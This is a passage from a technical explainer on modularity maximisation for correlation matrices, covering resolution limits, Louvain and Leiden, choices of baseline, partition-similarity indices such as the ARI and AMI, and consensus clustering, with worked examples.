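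Their example is a ring of 30 cliques, each with five nodes all linked to one another and a single link to the next clique. The total k of a clique is 22 and 2m is 660, so the baseline predicts 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 links between neighbouring cliques, fewer than the one they have. Q is 0.876 with every clique separate and 0.888 with the cliques merged in pairs. In a ring of 20 cliques, the baseline would predict 1.1 links, and Q would be higher with the cliques separate. For two groups joined to each other and to the rest of the network by single links, merging raises Q when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network. If the groups have many outside links, merging can raise Q even when each contains up to a quarter of all the links in the network.

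Louvain's intermediate partitions can help reveal when small groups have been merged. When Blondel and colleagues ran the method on this ring, the first round found all 30 cliques and the second merged them into pairs. Saving the partition from every round requires no extra runs, and it shows whether a large group was built from distinct smaller ones.

Modularity maximisation is less likely to merge distinct groups in a correlation matrix than in a sparse network, though it still can. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, changed the ring of cliques so that each clique spread the weight of its two outside links evenly over all the other cliques. The weight between any two cliques then shrank as the network grew, just as the baseline did, so merging cliques never increased modularity. A correlation matrix behaves the same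 way when all its groups are about equally related to one another.

The problem returns when two groups are slightly closer than average. Suppose 100 units form 20 groups of five, with correlations of 0.8 inside groups and 0.2 between them, except that the correlation between two of the groups is 0.3. The baseline between these two groups is 0.23, so at γ = 1 the best partition merges them. Removing 16 of the other groups leaves 20 units and raises the baseline between the same two groups to 0.35. The best partition then separates them, even though the correlations among their units haven't changed. In a trained network, recording more units can therefore change whether the units already in the analysis are placed in the same module.

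Raising γ to 2 recovers all 20 groups here, but it doesn't remove the limit. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues show in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that every fixed γ has a size below which groups can go undetected, and changing γ only changes that size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that a low γ merges small groups while a high γ splits large ones. In test networks with groups of very different sizes, no value of γ avoided both errors, even when other methods found the groups easily.

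A similar conflict arises between tight and loose groups of correlated units. Suppose all units have the same k, two tight groups correlate with each other at 0.4, and a third group is held together by correlations of only 0.35. Separating the tight groups requires a cut-off above 0.4, which breaks up the loose one. A practical response, which Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend in general terms, is to search each group afterwards for smaller ones. Avellone, Bartesaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Null-adjusted persistence function for high-resolution community detection*, replace Q altogether. Their score is the share of each group's own link weight that stays inside it, minus the expected share, summed over groups. They prove that it has no resolution limit, but studies of trained networks still mostly need Q for their results to be comparable with earlier ones.

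### Many partitions score almost the same

Even when the correct partition has the highest Q, other partitions can score almost as well. Good and colleagues calculated that merging two of n equally sized groups lowers Q by at most 2/n², or 0.005 for 20 groups. In the 100-unit example, the highest Q is 0.095, and merging two ordinary groups, whose units correlate at 0.8 within groups and 0.2 between them, lowers it by only 0.0005. An error of about 0.02 in the average correlation between the two groups would be enough to give the merged partition the higher Q. Errors in single correlations can easily be larger, such as the 0.07 estimated earlier for slowly changing activity.

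There are also a great many near-ties of this kind. For a network with n real groups, Good and colleagues put the number of competing partitions between 2^(n−1) and the number of ways to partition n objects. With 20 groups, the range is from about half a million to 52 trillion, and dense networks, including correlation matrices, lie towards the upper end. The problem therefore gets worse as a network becomes more modular. Good and colleagues call the landscape "glassy", meaning that it has a broad, high plateau with many small peaks and no clear summit.

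When partitions tie exactly for the highest Q, the result can mislead a researcher. Suppose six units each respond to one of six directions around a circle, so that each correlates at 0.5 with its two neighbours and at 0 with the rest. The units form a continuous ring with no boundaries, yet five partitions share the highest Q of 0.167. Two of them divide the ring into three pairs of neighbours, with no pairs in common, and the other three divide it into two groups of three adjacent units. Which partition Louvain returns depends on the order in which it visits the units and on how it breaks ties. A researcher who ran it once would see distinct groups and might well name them as modules.

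In real networks the disagreements can be just as serious. Good and colleagues sampled about 1,200 partitions of the chemical reaction network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes. They then kept each partition's nine largest groups and merged the rest into one. This would have removed most of the differences if the high-scoring partitions had differed only in their small groups, but it reduced the average distance between partitions by just 0.05%. The partitions disagreed about the largest groups, which a paper would be most likely to describe.

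*Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) compares eight fast methods with an exact but slow algorithm on 80 networks. On average, the fast methods found a partition with the highest possible Q in 19.4% of the networks. Partitions with nearly the highest Q often grouped the nodes very differently from the optimal one. Blondel and colleagues reported in 2008 that the order in which Louvain visits nodes seemed to make little difference to the Q it reaches. Both findings can hold, because two runs can reach nearly the same Q with quite different groups.

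Running Louvain once and reporting the result is therefore poor practice. Betzel thinks keeping the highest-scoring of many runs is little better, because noise in the links makes a small advantage in Q meaningless. He prefers to combine the runs into a consensus, based on how often each pair of units lands in the same group. *Luxury resale volume and composition shifted during the COVID-19 tourism shock* (2026), which groups brands that customers buy together, pools 100 Louvain runs in this way and also reports how closely 40 runs agree. Poor agreement is worth reporting because it shows that the matrix does not determine the groups.

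### What the Leiden algorithm repairs

Another defect of Louvain comes from its search rather than from Q. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that it can return groups that are poorly connected internally, or even disconnected. Suppose a group consists of two clusters that only one unit connects. If that unit later moves to another group, the two clusters have no link left between them. Moving any one of the remaining units to another existing group may still lower Q, so they all stay. Aggregation then turns the disconnected group into a single node, which Louvain cannot split.

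In six large networks, including ones of film actors, web pages and scientific papers, Traag and colleagues found that up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were split into separate pieces. Restarting Louvain from its own result raised Q but made the splitting worse, because it moved more of the connecting units out of their groups.

Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement phase before aggregation. It splits each group back into single units, then merges units within the group, but only those that are well connected to the rest of it. It chooses at random among the mergers that don't lower Q, favouring larger gains. A badly connected group usually ends up in several pieces. Each piece becomes a node in the smaller network, and these nodes start in the same group but can leave it.

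Traag and colleagues proved that every group is connected after each run of Leiden. If each run starts from the previous result, Leiden eventually reaches a partition in which moving any set of units from one group to another would not raise Q. Badly connected groups were more common with Leiden than with Louvain after one run, but less common from the second run onwards. Leiden was also up to 20 times faster on these networks and reached a higher Q on all of them, though often by less than 0.01.

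The guarantee of connected groups is less useful for a correlation matrix, because nearly every pair of units has some link, if only by chance, so a group is rarely disconnected. The guarantee about moving sets of units is more useful, since Louvain can miss improvements that require several units to move together.

Leiden does not remove the resolution limit, although researchers often credit it with doing so. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), for example, lists the limit among the problems that Leiden was developed to address. Traag and colleagues state that the limit is independent of the problem that Leiden fixes. The limit is a property of Q, so it affects any algorithm that maximises Q, and a better search may reach the wrongly merged partition more reliably. A different score, the constant Potts model, does remove the limit. It compares every link with the same fixed value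 instead of with k_i k_j / 2m. Both Leiden and Louvain can maximise this score.

With Leiden, different partitions can still have nearly equal Q, and the algorithm makes random choices, so its results vary from run to run. It therefore needs repeated runs and a careful choice of γ, as Louvain does. Both algorithms will also divide a matrix of pure noise into groups, often with a fairly high Q.

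## What should count as the expected correlation between two units?

The usual baseline, k_i k_j / 2m, comes from an imaginary rewiring in which links are cut and rejoined at random. This makes sense for friendships, but correlations constrain one another. In the six-unit example, with correlations of 0.8 within blocks and 0.2 between them, suppose the links 1–3 and 4–6 swap weights with the links 1–4 and 3–6. Every unit still has a total of 2.2, so the rewiring allows this swap. But unit 2 still correlates at 0.8 with both unit 1 and unit 3, so those two must correlate at 0.28 or more. The swap has put them at 0.2, so no recording could produce this matrix.

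The choice of baseline determines which groups modularity maximisation finds. As Betzel points out, this distinguishes the baseline from the null distributions that researchers use afterwards to test significance.

### What the usual baseline removes

MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what k_i k_j / 2m does to a full correlation matrix, with its signs and the 1s on its diagonal. First rescale each unit's activity x_i to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that correlations equal covariances. Then add up the activity of all the units at each time step to get a total signal, X. It follows that

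k_i = Σ_j C_ij = Cov(x_i, X)

2m = Σ_i k_i = Cov(X, X) = Var(X)

k_i k_j / 2m = Cov(x_i, X) × Cov(x_j, X) / Var(X) = Corr(x_i, X) × Corr(x_j, X)

where C_ij is the correlation between units i and j. The last product is the correlation that two units would have if they shared nothing except the total signal. It is also what the partial-correlation formula subtracts to control for that signal. At γ = 1, then, modularity groups units by what remains of their correlations after a straight-line fit has removed the total, which neuroscientists call the global signal. *Community detection in temporal multilayer networks, with an application to correlation networks* (2015) derives the baseline from partial correlation in the same way.

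With the diagonal kept, the six units have k = 3.2 and 2m = 19.2, so the baseline is 0.53. Subtracting it leaves remainders of 0.27 for pairs within a block and −0.33 for pairs in different blocks. Each row of remainders, including the diagonal, must add up to zero, so some pairs are usually negative even when every correlation is positive. Here the two blocks look opposed although their units correlate at +0.2. Describing two modules as opposed therefore requires checking the original correlations first.

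Removing the diagonal makes the derivation approximate. It changes the baseline substantially for six units (0.37 instead of 0.53) but usually only slightly for a hundred. If 100 units all correlate at 0.2, the baseline is 0.198 without the diagonal and 0.208 with it.

Removing the global signal is sometimes the right choice. Suppose 50 units correlate at 0.9 with a shared input, another 50 correlate with it at 0.3, and the units have nothing else in common. Pairs from the first set correlate at 0.81, pairs from the second at 0.09, and mixed pairs at 0.27. The first set looks like a tight module, but its units differ from the rest only in how strongly they follow the shared input. The usual baseline predicts all three values to within about 0.01, so subtracting it leaves almost no correlation by which to group the units.

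This baseline causes problems when one module is large enough to dominate the sum of correlations. Suppose 90 units correlate with one another at 0.5, another 10 also correlate with one another at 0.5, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The baseline inside the large group is 0.499, so its pairs exceed expectation by only 0.001, while pairs in the small group exceed it by 0.49. With 1,000 samples, chance errors in the correlations are around 0.02, well above the 0.001 excess, so Louvain can raise Q by splitting the large group according to these errors.

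MacMahon and Garlaschelli illustrate this bias with 1,000 signals in eight unrelated groups, the smallest with 4 members and the largest with 502. The baseline predicts a correlation of 0.37 between members of the two largest groups, even though they are unrelated, and 0.75 within the largest. Changing γ multiplies every expected correlation by the same number, so the relative bias stays the same. Masuda and colleagues report that on test problems with groups of different sizes, the usual baseline does worse than one that is the same for every pair.

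### The link to k-means

k-means is probably the most common way to cluster data of any kind. It looks for a chosen number of groups such that each unit's activity is as close as possible to the average activity of its group. Rubinov (2025), in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, showed that it is closely related to modularity. If the excess weight inside each module is divided by the number of units in the module, maximising modularity becomes the same problem as running k-means on the matrix of remainders. It is also nearly the same as running k-means on the recordings themselves after removing the global signal.

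The equivalence is only approximate, for a few reasons. Removing the global signal from a recording leaves some units with less variation than others, and correlating them again scales each unit's variation back up to 1. Rubinov's example data were fMRI recordings of 360 brain regions, averaged over 100 people. In these data, the rescaling multiplied the remaining correlations by between 0.87 and 1.13. Rubinov had also converted the correlations to a scale from 0 to 1, on which unrelated regions score 0.5. The argument relies on all the units having similar totals, as they did here. It is weaker for a matrix in which positive and negative correlations cancel.

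Ordinary modularity also doesn't divide by module size. A module of 50 units has 1,225 pairs and a module of 5 has 10, so with the same average excess per pair the larger one contributes about 122 times as much to Q. Dividing by size would reduce this ratio to about 12. So although ordinary modularity treats the global signal the same way as this version of k-means, maximising it can give different groups.

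Rubinov argues that the baseline is better understood as a step in processing the data than as a model of chance. This view is helpful because it turns an obscure choice of formula into the familiar question of whether to remove the global signal. It also exposes a problem with using the baseline when the global signal was already removed before the units were correlated. The k's are then all close to zero, and k_i k_j / 2m divides one tiny number by another.

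### Weighing positive and negative links separately

The same breakdown can happen without any preprocessing. In the earlier example of two rising units (A and B) and two falling ones (C and D), the four activities add up to 10 at every time step. Because the total never varies, 2m is zero and the baseline is 0/0. *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (2008) gives a three-node case in which the formula returns a value, but a useless one. The case corresponds to two identical units and a third that is their exact opposite. Each unit has a perfect positive or negative correlation with the total, so the baseline equals the actual correlation for every pair and Q is 0 for every grouping.

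Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, avoid the cancellation by splitting the matrix into its positive and negative links:

Q* = (1/v⁺) Σ (w⁺_ij − e⁺_ij) − (1/(v⁺ + v⁻)) Σ (w⁻_ij − e⁻_ij)

Both sums run over pairs in the same group. The weight w⁺_ij is the correlation between units i and j if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The weight w⁻_ij is the correlation's absolute value if it is negative, and 0 otherwise. The totals of these weights over the whole matrix are v⁺ and v⁻. Each sign has its own baseline, e_ij = s_i s_j / v, where s_i is the sum of unit i's weights of that sign and v is the total for that sign. Grouping A with B and C with D gives 0.50 from the positive weights and 0.35 from the negative ones, for a Q* of 0.85, while putting all four units in one group gives a Q* of 0.

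Rubinov and Sporns use different divisors for the two halves because they consider positive links more informative. A positive correlation suggests which module a unit belongs to, whereas a negative one only suggests where it doesn't belong. When positive and negative links have equal total weight, the positive links have twice the influence.

One test of this design starts with 100 nodes in four equal modules, with a positive link between every two nodes in the same module. Negative links are then added between modules until every pair of nodes has a link. All the new links fit the modules, so a sensible score should rise gradually, and Q* does, from 0.75 to 0.94. Adding the two halves, each divided by its own total, makes the score jump from 0.75 to 1.25 at the first negative link. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (2008) instead divides both halves by the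 combined total, which makes the score fall to 0.37 by the end.

Tanner and colleagues used Q* with Louvain to find the four modules in their decision network. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, used the simple sum for neurons in two families of language models, after dropping correlations weaker than 0.1. The simple sum can give a few negative links far too much weight. Liu also scored random sets of neurons the same way, so the comparison between sets is more reliable than the scores themselves.

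Q* still has the problem described at the start of this section. Masuda and colleagues object that it assumes links are independent and that positive links can move without affecting negative ones, but neither assumption holds for correlations. Rubinov also now calls such extensions ad hoc and suggests removing whole components of the matrix instead.

### Removing noise with random-matrix theory

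Principal component analysis splits the correlation matrix of N units into N components. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the total variation it accounts for, and the eigenvalues always add up to N. If the units were unrelated and the recording endless, every eigenvalue would be 1. With T independent samples, random-matrix theory predicts that chance alone will spread them between

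(1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))²

If 100 units were independent, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix over 1,000 samples would fall between about 0.47 and 1.73. MacMahon and Garlaschelli therefore treat every component with an eigenvalue up to 1.73 as noise and use the sum of those components as the expected correlation. Modularity maximisation then groups units by the correlations that remain, which come from the components with larger eigenvalues.

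The largest component often needs separate treatment. In a correlation matrix of 445 American stocks over 2,500 trading days, the upper limit for eigenvalues due to noise was about 2, and the largest eigenvalue was about 175. Every stock had the same sign in that component because they all tend to rise and fall with the market. When MacMahon and Garlaschelli subtracted only the diagonal, Louvain put all the stocks in one group. After they subtracted both the noise and the market component, Louvain found five groups, which only partly matched the standard industry sectors.

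The six units show why this happens. Their eigenvalues are 3.2, 2.0 and four of 0.2. With 100 samples the limit is 1.55, so two components exceed it (the theory assumes large N, so the limit is rough here). The two components sum to 0.87 for pairs within a block and 0.2 for pairs in different blocks. Both values are positive, so a single group of six scores highest. The largest component contributes 0.53 to every pair. Subtracting it leaves 0.33 within blocks and −0.33 between them, which recovers the two blocks. Because all six units have the same k, the largest component equals the usual baseline.

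Masuda and colleagues say that removing the largest component makes sense only if every unit has the same sign in it. This check is important for trained networks because, in a decision network with two opposing modules, the strongest component may well be the contrast between them, with positive values in one module and negative values in the other. Removing it would erase the main result. Even when the component is a genuine global signal, whether to remove it can depend on the question. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014), which studies dengue fever, describes both options and removes only the noise.

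If the largest component is removed, the limit for the others must also fall, because the eigenvalues add up to N and a large one leaves less for the rest. Masuda and colleagues multiply the limit by 1 − λ_max/N, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If λ_max is 40 in a network of 100 units, the limit drops from 1.73 to 1.04, and components between those two values now count as structure.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli tested the method on 1,000 artificial signals, divided into eight groups of 35 to 215. It recovered the groups perfectly or almost perfectly, even when the noise and the global signal were each stronger than the signal that defined a group. But they used 50,000 independent samples, or 50 per unit, and few recordings of trained networks have that many per unit.

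Slowly changing activity is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 unrelated units each correlate at 0.9 with their own previous value, and a researcher records 1,000 time steps. The largest eigenvalue produced by chance is then about 4.5 instead of 1.73, so many noise components would be mistaken for structure. Replacing T with the effective number of samples, 105, raises the limit only to 3.9, which is too low. It is safer to shift each unit's recording in time by a random amount, joining the end to the beginning, and set the limit from the largest eigenvalues that result. This preserves how slowly each unit changes but breaks the relationships between units.

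The method requires more samples than units, and the original correlations with their signs and diagonal. Standard Louvain code computes its baseline from the k's, so researchers need a version that accepts any matrix of remainders. The resulting Q values tend to be lower than ordinary ones and are not comparable with them.

Removing both noise and a global component may leave little group structure to detect. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tried this on five real datasets, and the best partition did not score significantly higher in any of them than it would in randomised matrices. Either those datasets have no groups beyond a global signal, or the baseline removes real groups along with that signal.

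### Using one value for every pair

The simplest baseline uses the same expected correlation for every pair of units, usually γ times the average over all pairs. In the six-unit example the average is 0.44, which again separates the two blocks. This baseline doesn't become stricter inside a large module. In the example with groups of 90 and 10 units, the average correlation is about 0.41, so pairs inside either group exceed it by the same 0.09.

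Rubinov showed that, with the additional division by module size, the constant baseline gives exactly ordinary k-means, without removal of the global signal. *Optimizing state change detection in functional temporal networks through dynamic community detection* (2018) also recommends the constant baseline for correlations recorded over successive time windows, on the grounds that it better detects when modules merge from one window to the next.

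Another advantage of a fixed value such as 0.5, as in the constant Potts model, is that it doesn't change when unrelated units are added to the analysis, unlike a multiple of the average.

The constant baseline does poorly when units follow a shared input to different degrees, a case the usual baseline handles well. Among the 100 units in that example, the 50 strong followers correlate at 0.81, far above the average of about 0.36, so the constant baseline would group them as a module. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* found the same failure in a direct test. It generated correlation matrices that matched the real ones in each unit's total correlation but were otherwise as random as possible. With a constant baseline, modularity maximisation found significant groups in these matrices for every dataset.

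| Baseline | What it subtracts | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, k_i k_j / 2m | The correlation that the global signal explains | Mostly positive correlations and one signal that reaches units unequally | Penalises large modules; breaks down when signs cancel |
| Signed, Q* | A separate k-based baseline for positive and negative links | Modules that oppose each other | Treats links as independent; has the same basic bias against large modules |
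| Random-matrix | Components no larger than noise, with or without the largest | Many more independent samples than units | Slow activity lets noise through; removing the largest component can erase real modules |
| Constant | The same value for every pair | Modules of very different sizes | Groups units that merely follow a global signal strongly |

No formula can fully settle the choice between the usual baseline and the constant one, because a module that covers most of a network is hard to tell apart from a global signal. Knowing which inputs reach every unit can help. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) notes that researchers can swap the baseline in modularity without changing the rest of the procedure, so trying two takes little extra work. For a trained network with opposing modules, Q* and a constant baseline on the signed correlations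 are good choices to compare because they tend to fail in different circumstances. Groups that appear under both are less likely to be products of the baseline.

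## How is the similarity of two partitions measured?

Running Louvain twice on one matrix, or once on each of two matrices, produces two partitions of the same units. The group labels are arbitrary, so comparing them doesn't show how closely the partitions agree. If one run labels six units 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another labels them 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, every unit's label differs but the groups are identical. Renaming the groups to match works in this simple case, but not when one partition has four groups and the other has seven.

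The most common measures count the pairs of units that are in the same group in both partitions, or in different groups in both. They use pairs because whether two units share a group doesn't depend on the group's name.

### Counting pairs

The count starts from a contingency table, which has a row for each group in one partition and a column for each group in the other. Each cell holds the number of units that belong to both. Here is the table for the six-unit example after unit 3 moves from its block to the other one:

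| | Units 1, 2 | Units 3, 4, 5, 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Units 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A group of n units contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Applying this to the row totals, the column totals, the cells and the whole table gives four numbers:

- P₁ = 3 + 3 = 6 pairs are together in the original blocks.
- P₂ = 1 + 6 = 7 pairs are together in the new partition.
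- P₁₂ = 1 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 4 pairs are together in both.
- P_all = 15 pairs exist in total.

Two pairs are together only in the original blocks and three only in the new partition, which leaves six that are apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, here (4 + 6)/15 = 0.67. In general,

Rand index = (P_all + 2P₁₂ − P₁ − P₂) / P_all

The Rand index is hard to use because unrelated partitions also score highly. Two unrelated partitions of 100 units into four groups of 25 have an average Rand index of 0.63, and with 20 groups of five the average is 0.92. When a partition has many groups of similar size, most pairs of units are in different groups, so two such partitions agree about most pairs even when they are unrelated. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022) say in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* that, for this reason,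 the Rand index will generally lie between 0.70 and 1.00.

### Correcting for chance

The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which dates from 1985, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose we keep the group sizes of the second partition but deal out its labels to the units at random. Any given pair of units is then equally likely to receive any of the P_all pairs of labels, and P₂ of those consist of two identical labels. Each of the P₁ pairs that are together in the first partition therefore has a probability of P₂/P_all of being together in the second. The expected number of pairs together in both is

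expected P₁₂ = P₁ × P₂ / P_all

The ARI is the Rand index minus its expected value, divided by 1 minus its expected value. Substituting the formulas above simplifies this to

ARI = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂/P_all) / [ (P₁ + P₂)/2 − P₁P₂/P_all ]

For the moved unit, the expected P₁₂ is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. If units 3 and 4 swap groups instead, P₁ and P₂ are both 6 and P₁₂ falls to 2. The Rand index is then 0.47, the expected P₁₂ is 2.4, and the ARI is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4) = −0.11. A negative value means the partitions agree less than they would on average if the labels were shuffled at random.

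Moving just one of the six units lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.32. This is the highest value possible when one partition has groups of three and three and the other has groups of two and four, because P₁₂ can then only be 4 or 2. The ARI reaches 1 only if the partitions are identical, which requires the same group sizes.

### What counts as a high ARI

No threshold separates good agreement from bad. Warrens and van der Hoef consider values of such indices generally hard to interpret unless they are close to 0 or 1. Working out a few cases of about the right size can help. Suppose 100 units form four groups of 25, and each group exchanges equal numbers of units with each of the other three:

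| Units that change group | ARI |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 0.25 |
| 48 | 0.10 |

In the last row, 52 units are still in their original group, about twice as many as expected with random labels, so an ARI of 0.10 can reflect a real but weak similarity. These values apply only to four groups of equal size.

When the groups differ in size, the large ones dominate the ARI because the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. Warrens and van der Hoef compare partitions of 56 objects into two groups of 20 and two of 8. The ARI is 0.90 if the large groups match perfectly and the small ones are thoroughly mixed together, but 0.36 if the small groups match and the large ones are mixed. They also compared eight known classes of 336 bacterial proteins with four groups from k-means. The ARI was 0.73, although k-means had split both of the classes that contained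 only two proteins.

They therefore recommend a score for each group. If w is the share of a module's pairs that stay together in the other partition, the module's score is

(w − P₂/P_all) / (1 − P₂/P_all)

The score for a single module is 1 if the module stays intact and 0 if pairs of its members stay together only as often as expected by chance. This score is more useful than the ARI for a study that plans to lesion one particular module.

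The ARI also penalises refinement, which means dividing groups into smaller ones without moving units between them. If each of the four groups of 25 splits into groups of 12 and 13, the ARI is 0.58. This is lower than the 0.70 from moving 12 units to wrong groups, even though the split never puts units from different original groups together. Two partitions found at different values of γ may therefore have a low ARI only because one refines the other.

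Reporting the two adjusted Wallace indices instead of the ARI alone takes one extra number and distinguishes nested partitions from conflicting ones. One index is the share of pairs together in the first partition that are also together in the second, corrected for chance, and the other swaps the two partitions. For the split groups, the indices are 0.41 and 1, and the 1 means that every small group lies inside a large one. Warrens and van der Hoef show that the ARI is the harmonic mean of the two indices, 2ab/(a + b), which is 0.58 here.

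### The assumption of fixed group sizes

The chance correction shuffles labels while keeping the group sizes of both partitions. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that few clustering methods fix these sizes in advance. They ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with ten groups each time, and almost every run produced a different set of sizes. For a method like k-means, they propose calculating the expected agreement over all partitions with the same number of groups. If one of the partitions is a known reference, they propose holding it fixed and randomising only the other.

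The choice of ARI version can reverse a conclusion. Gates and Ahn applied another clustering method to 35 studies of gene activity in cancer. In seven of them, agreement with the known classes was above chance by the usual ARI but below chance by the version that fixed only the number of groups. In three others, the reverse was true. The two versions could disagree in this way even when the usual ARI was above 0.4.

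The usual ARI is a reasonable default for Louvain partitions, provided that a study also reports the group sizes. Because Louvain fixes neither the number of groups nor their sizes, the similarity expected by chance could instead be averaged over every possible partition. For the six units, this lowers the score for the moved unit from 0.32 to 0.13. But this average is an odd comparison for larger networks, and Gates and Ahn themselves call it an extreme case. A random partition of 100 units has nearly 30 groups on average, and Louvain rarely returns anything like that from a correlation matrix.

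### Purity and measures based on information

Purity applies when one partition consists of known labels. Each group in the other partition takes the label that most of its members have, and purity is the share of units whose known label matches their group's. In the example with the moved unit, purity is 5/6, or 0.83.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's group in one partition reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. The uncertainty within a single partition is its entropy,

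H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of units in group i. Two equal groups have an entropy of 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The mutual information between two partitions is

MI = Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ [ pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ) ]

where pᵢⱼ is the share of units in cell (i, j) of the contingency table. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides this by an upper limit, often the average of the two entropies, so that identical partitions score 1. Variation of information is the uncertainty that remains in both directions, H₁ + H₂ − 2MI. It is 0 for identical partitions and grows as they diverge. It behaves like a true distance, in that going from one partition to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

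Like the ARI, the adjusted mutual information (AMI) from *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) subtracts the value expected when labels are shuffled with group sizes held fixed. The table compares several partitions with the original two blocks of three.

| Partition | Purity | NMI | Variation of information (bits) | Rand | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
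| The same two blocks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit moved | 0.83 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Two units swapped | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 0.47 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Three random pairs (average) | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Six groups of one | 1 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| One group of six | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Pairing the six units at random gives an average purity of 0.70 and NMI of 0.31, because in nine of the 15 possible pairings, two of the three pairs fall entirely inside a block by chance. Putting each unit in its own group requires no knowledge of the blocks, yet it achieves perfect purity. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, point out that it also achieves the highest possible mutual information, when the sensible answer would be zero. A weakness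 of variation of information is that moving one unit and merging everything into one group both give a distance of exactly 1 bit from the blocks.

Jerdee and colleagues also criticise the usual normalisation, which divides by the average of the two entropies, because it makes the score depend on the entropy of the partition under test. They instead divide by the entropy of the known labels alone. They combine this with reduced mutual information, a corrected measure that subtracts the information contained in the contingency table itself. When they compared community-detection algorithms on many artificial networks, the conventional measures were biased towards algorithms that found too many groups. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score*, a standard software routine, NMI is not adjusted for chance and AMI may be preferable.

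*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2016) recommends the ARI when the reference groups are large and of equal size, and the AMI when sizes are unbalanced and some groups are small. *Empirical Study of Partitions Similarity Measures* (Alfalah, Ouarbya and Howroyd) compared how the Rand index, the ARI, variation of information and normalised variation of information behaved on random partitions, after small changes and at different data sizes. The ARI did well overall. Modules in trained networks often differ in size, so it is sensible to report both the ARI and the AMI.

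### Runs, halves, inputs and known labels

Agreement between repeated Louvain runs doesn't show that the matrix is reliable, because every run uses the same matrix, with the same chance correlations. The average ARI over all pairs of runs can also mislead. The earlier example of six units in a ring has two equally good divisions into pairs of neighbours, and the ARI between them is −0.25. If 50 runs return one division and 50 the other, any two runs agree either perfectly or worse than chance, but the average ARI is 0.37, which suggests moderate agreement. A histogram of the ARI values would show the two separate values.

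Splitting the data in half tests more. The researcher computes a correlation matrix from each half, partitions each matrix and compares the two partitions. The halves should contain different trials or different texts. If activity changes slowly, splitting the data into odd and even time steps makes the halves agree too well, because neighbouring steps share most of their accidental fluctuations. Each half has only half the samples, so this test somewhat understates the reliability of a partition computed from all the data.

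The agreement between partitions from two halves of the data is the baseline for comparing partitions from different inputs. If two halves of one task's data give partitions with an ARI of 0.6, an ARI of 0.5 between two tasks is little evidence that the modules have changed.

A partition can be repeatable and still be an artefact. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* includes artificial questionnaires answered by a single homogeneous population. With one measure of similarity between respondents, community detection split them in two along the main axis of variation, although no subgroups existed. Such a split would probably recur in new data, because the axis is real. With a different measure, the partition was confused and unstable, as it should be for data without groups.

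Comparing a partition with known labels is the most informative use of a similarity measure, if trustworthy labels exist. These labels may be groups that a researcher built into artificial data, or the known roles of attention heads. Soligo and colleagues instead use the ARI to compare modules found from activity with modules found from weights. In *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome*, a brain imaging study, Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues (2026) mapped how strongly genes and environment influence the correlations between 100 brain regions. They then used the ARI to compare the communities in those maps with seven established brain networks.

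Raghav and colleagues describe their comparison as independent of the number or size of modules, but this overstates how independent the ARI is. If the seven networks had 14 regions each and a partition merged them into two large groups without splitting any, the ARI would be only 0.26. The adjusted Wallace indices would help here too, by distinguishing a partition that merges whole networks from one that matches them poorly.

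### Building a consensus

The consensus that Betzel prefers to any single run starts from a co-assignment matrix, which records the share of runs that put each pair of units in the same group. The version most popular in brain research has these steps:

1. Run Louvain many times and compute the co-assignment matrix.
2. Treat this matrix as a new network and maximise modularity on it many times. The baseline is the average co-assignment over all pairs, which is what shuffling the labels within each run would give.
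3. If every run now returns the same partition, that is the consensus. Otherwise, build a new co-assignment matrix from these runs and repeat.

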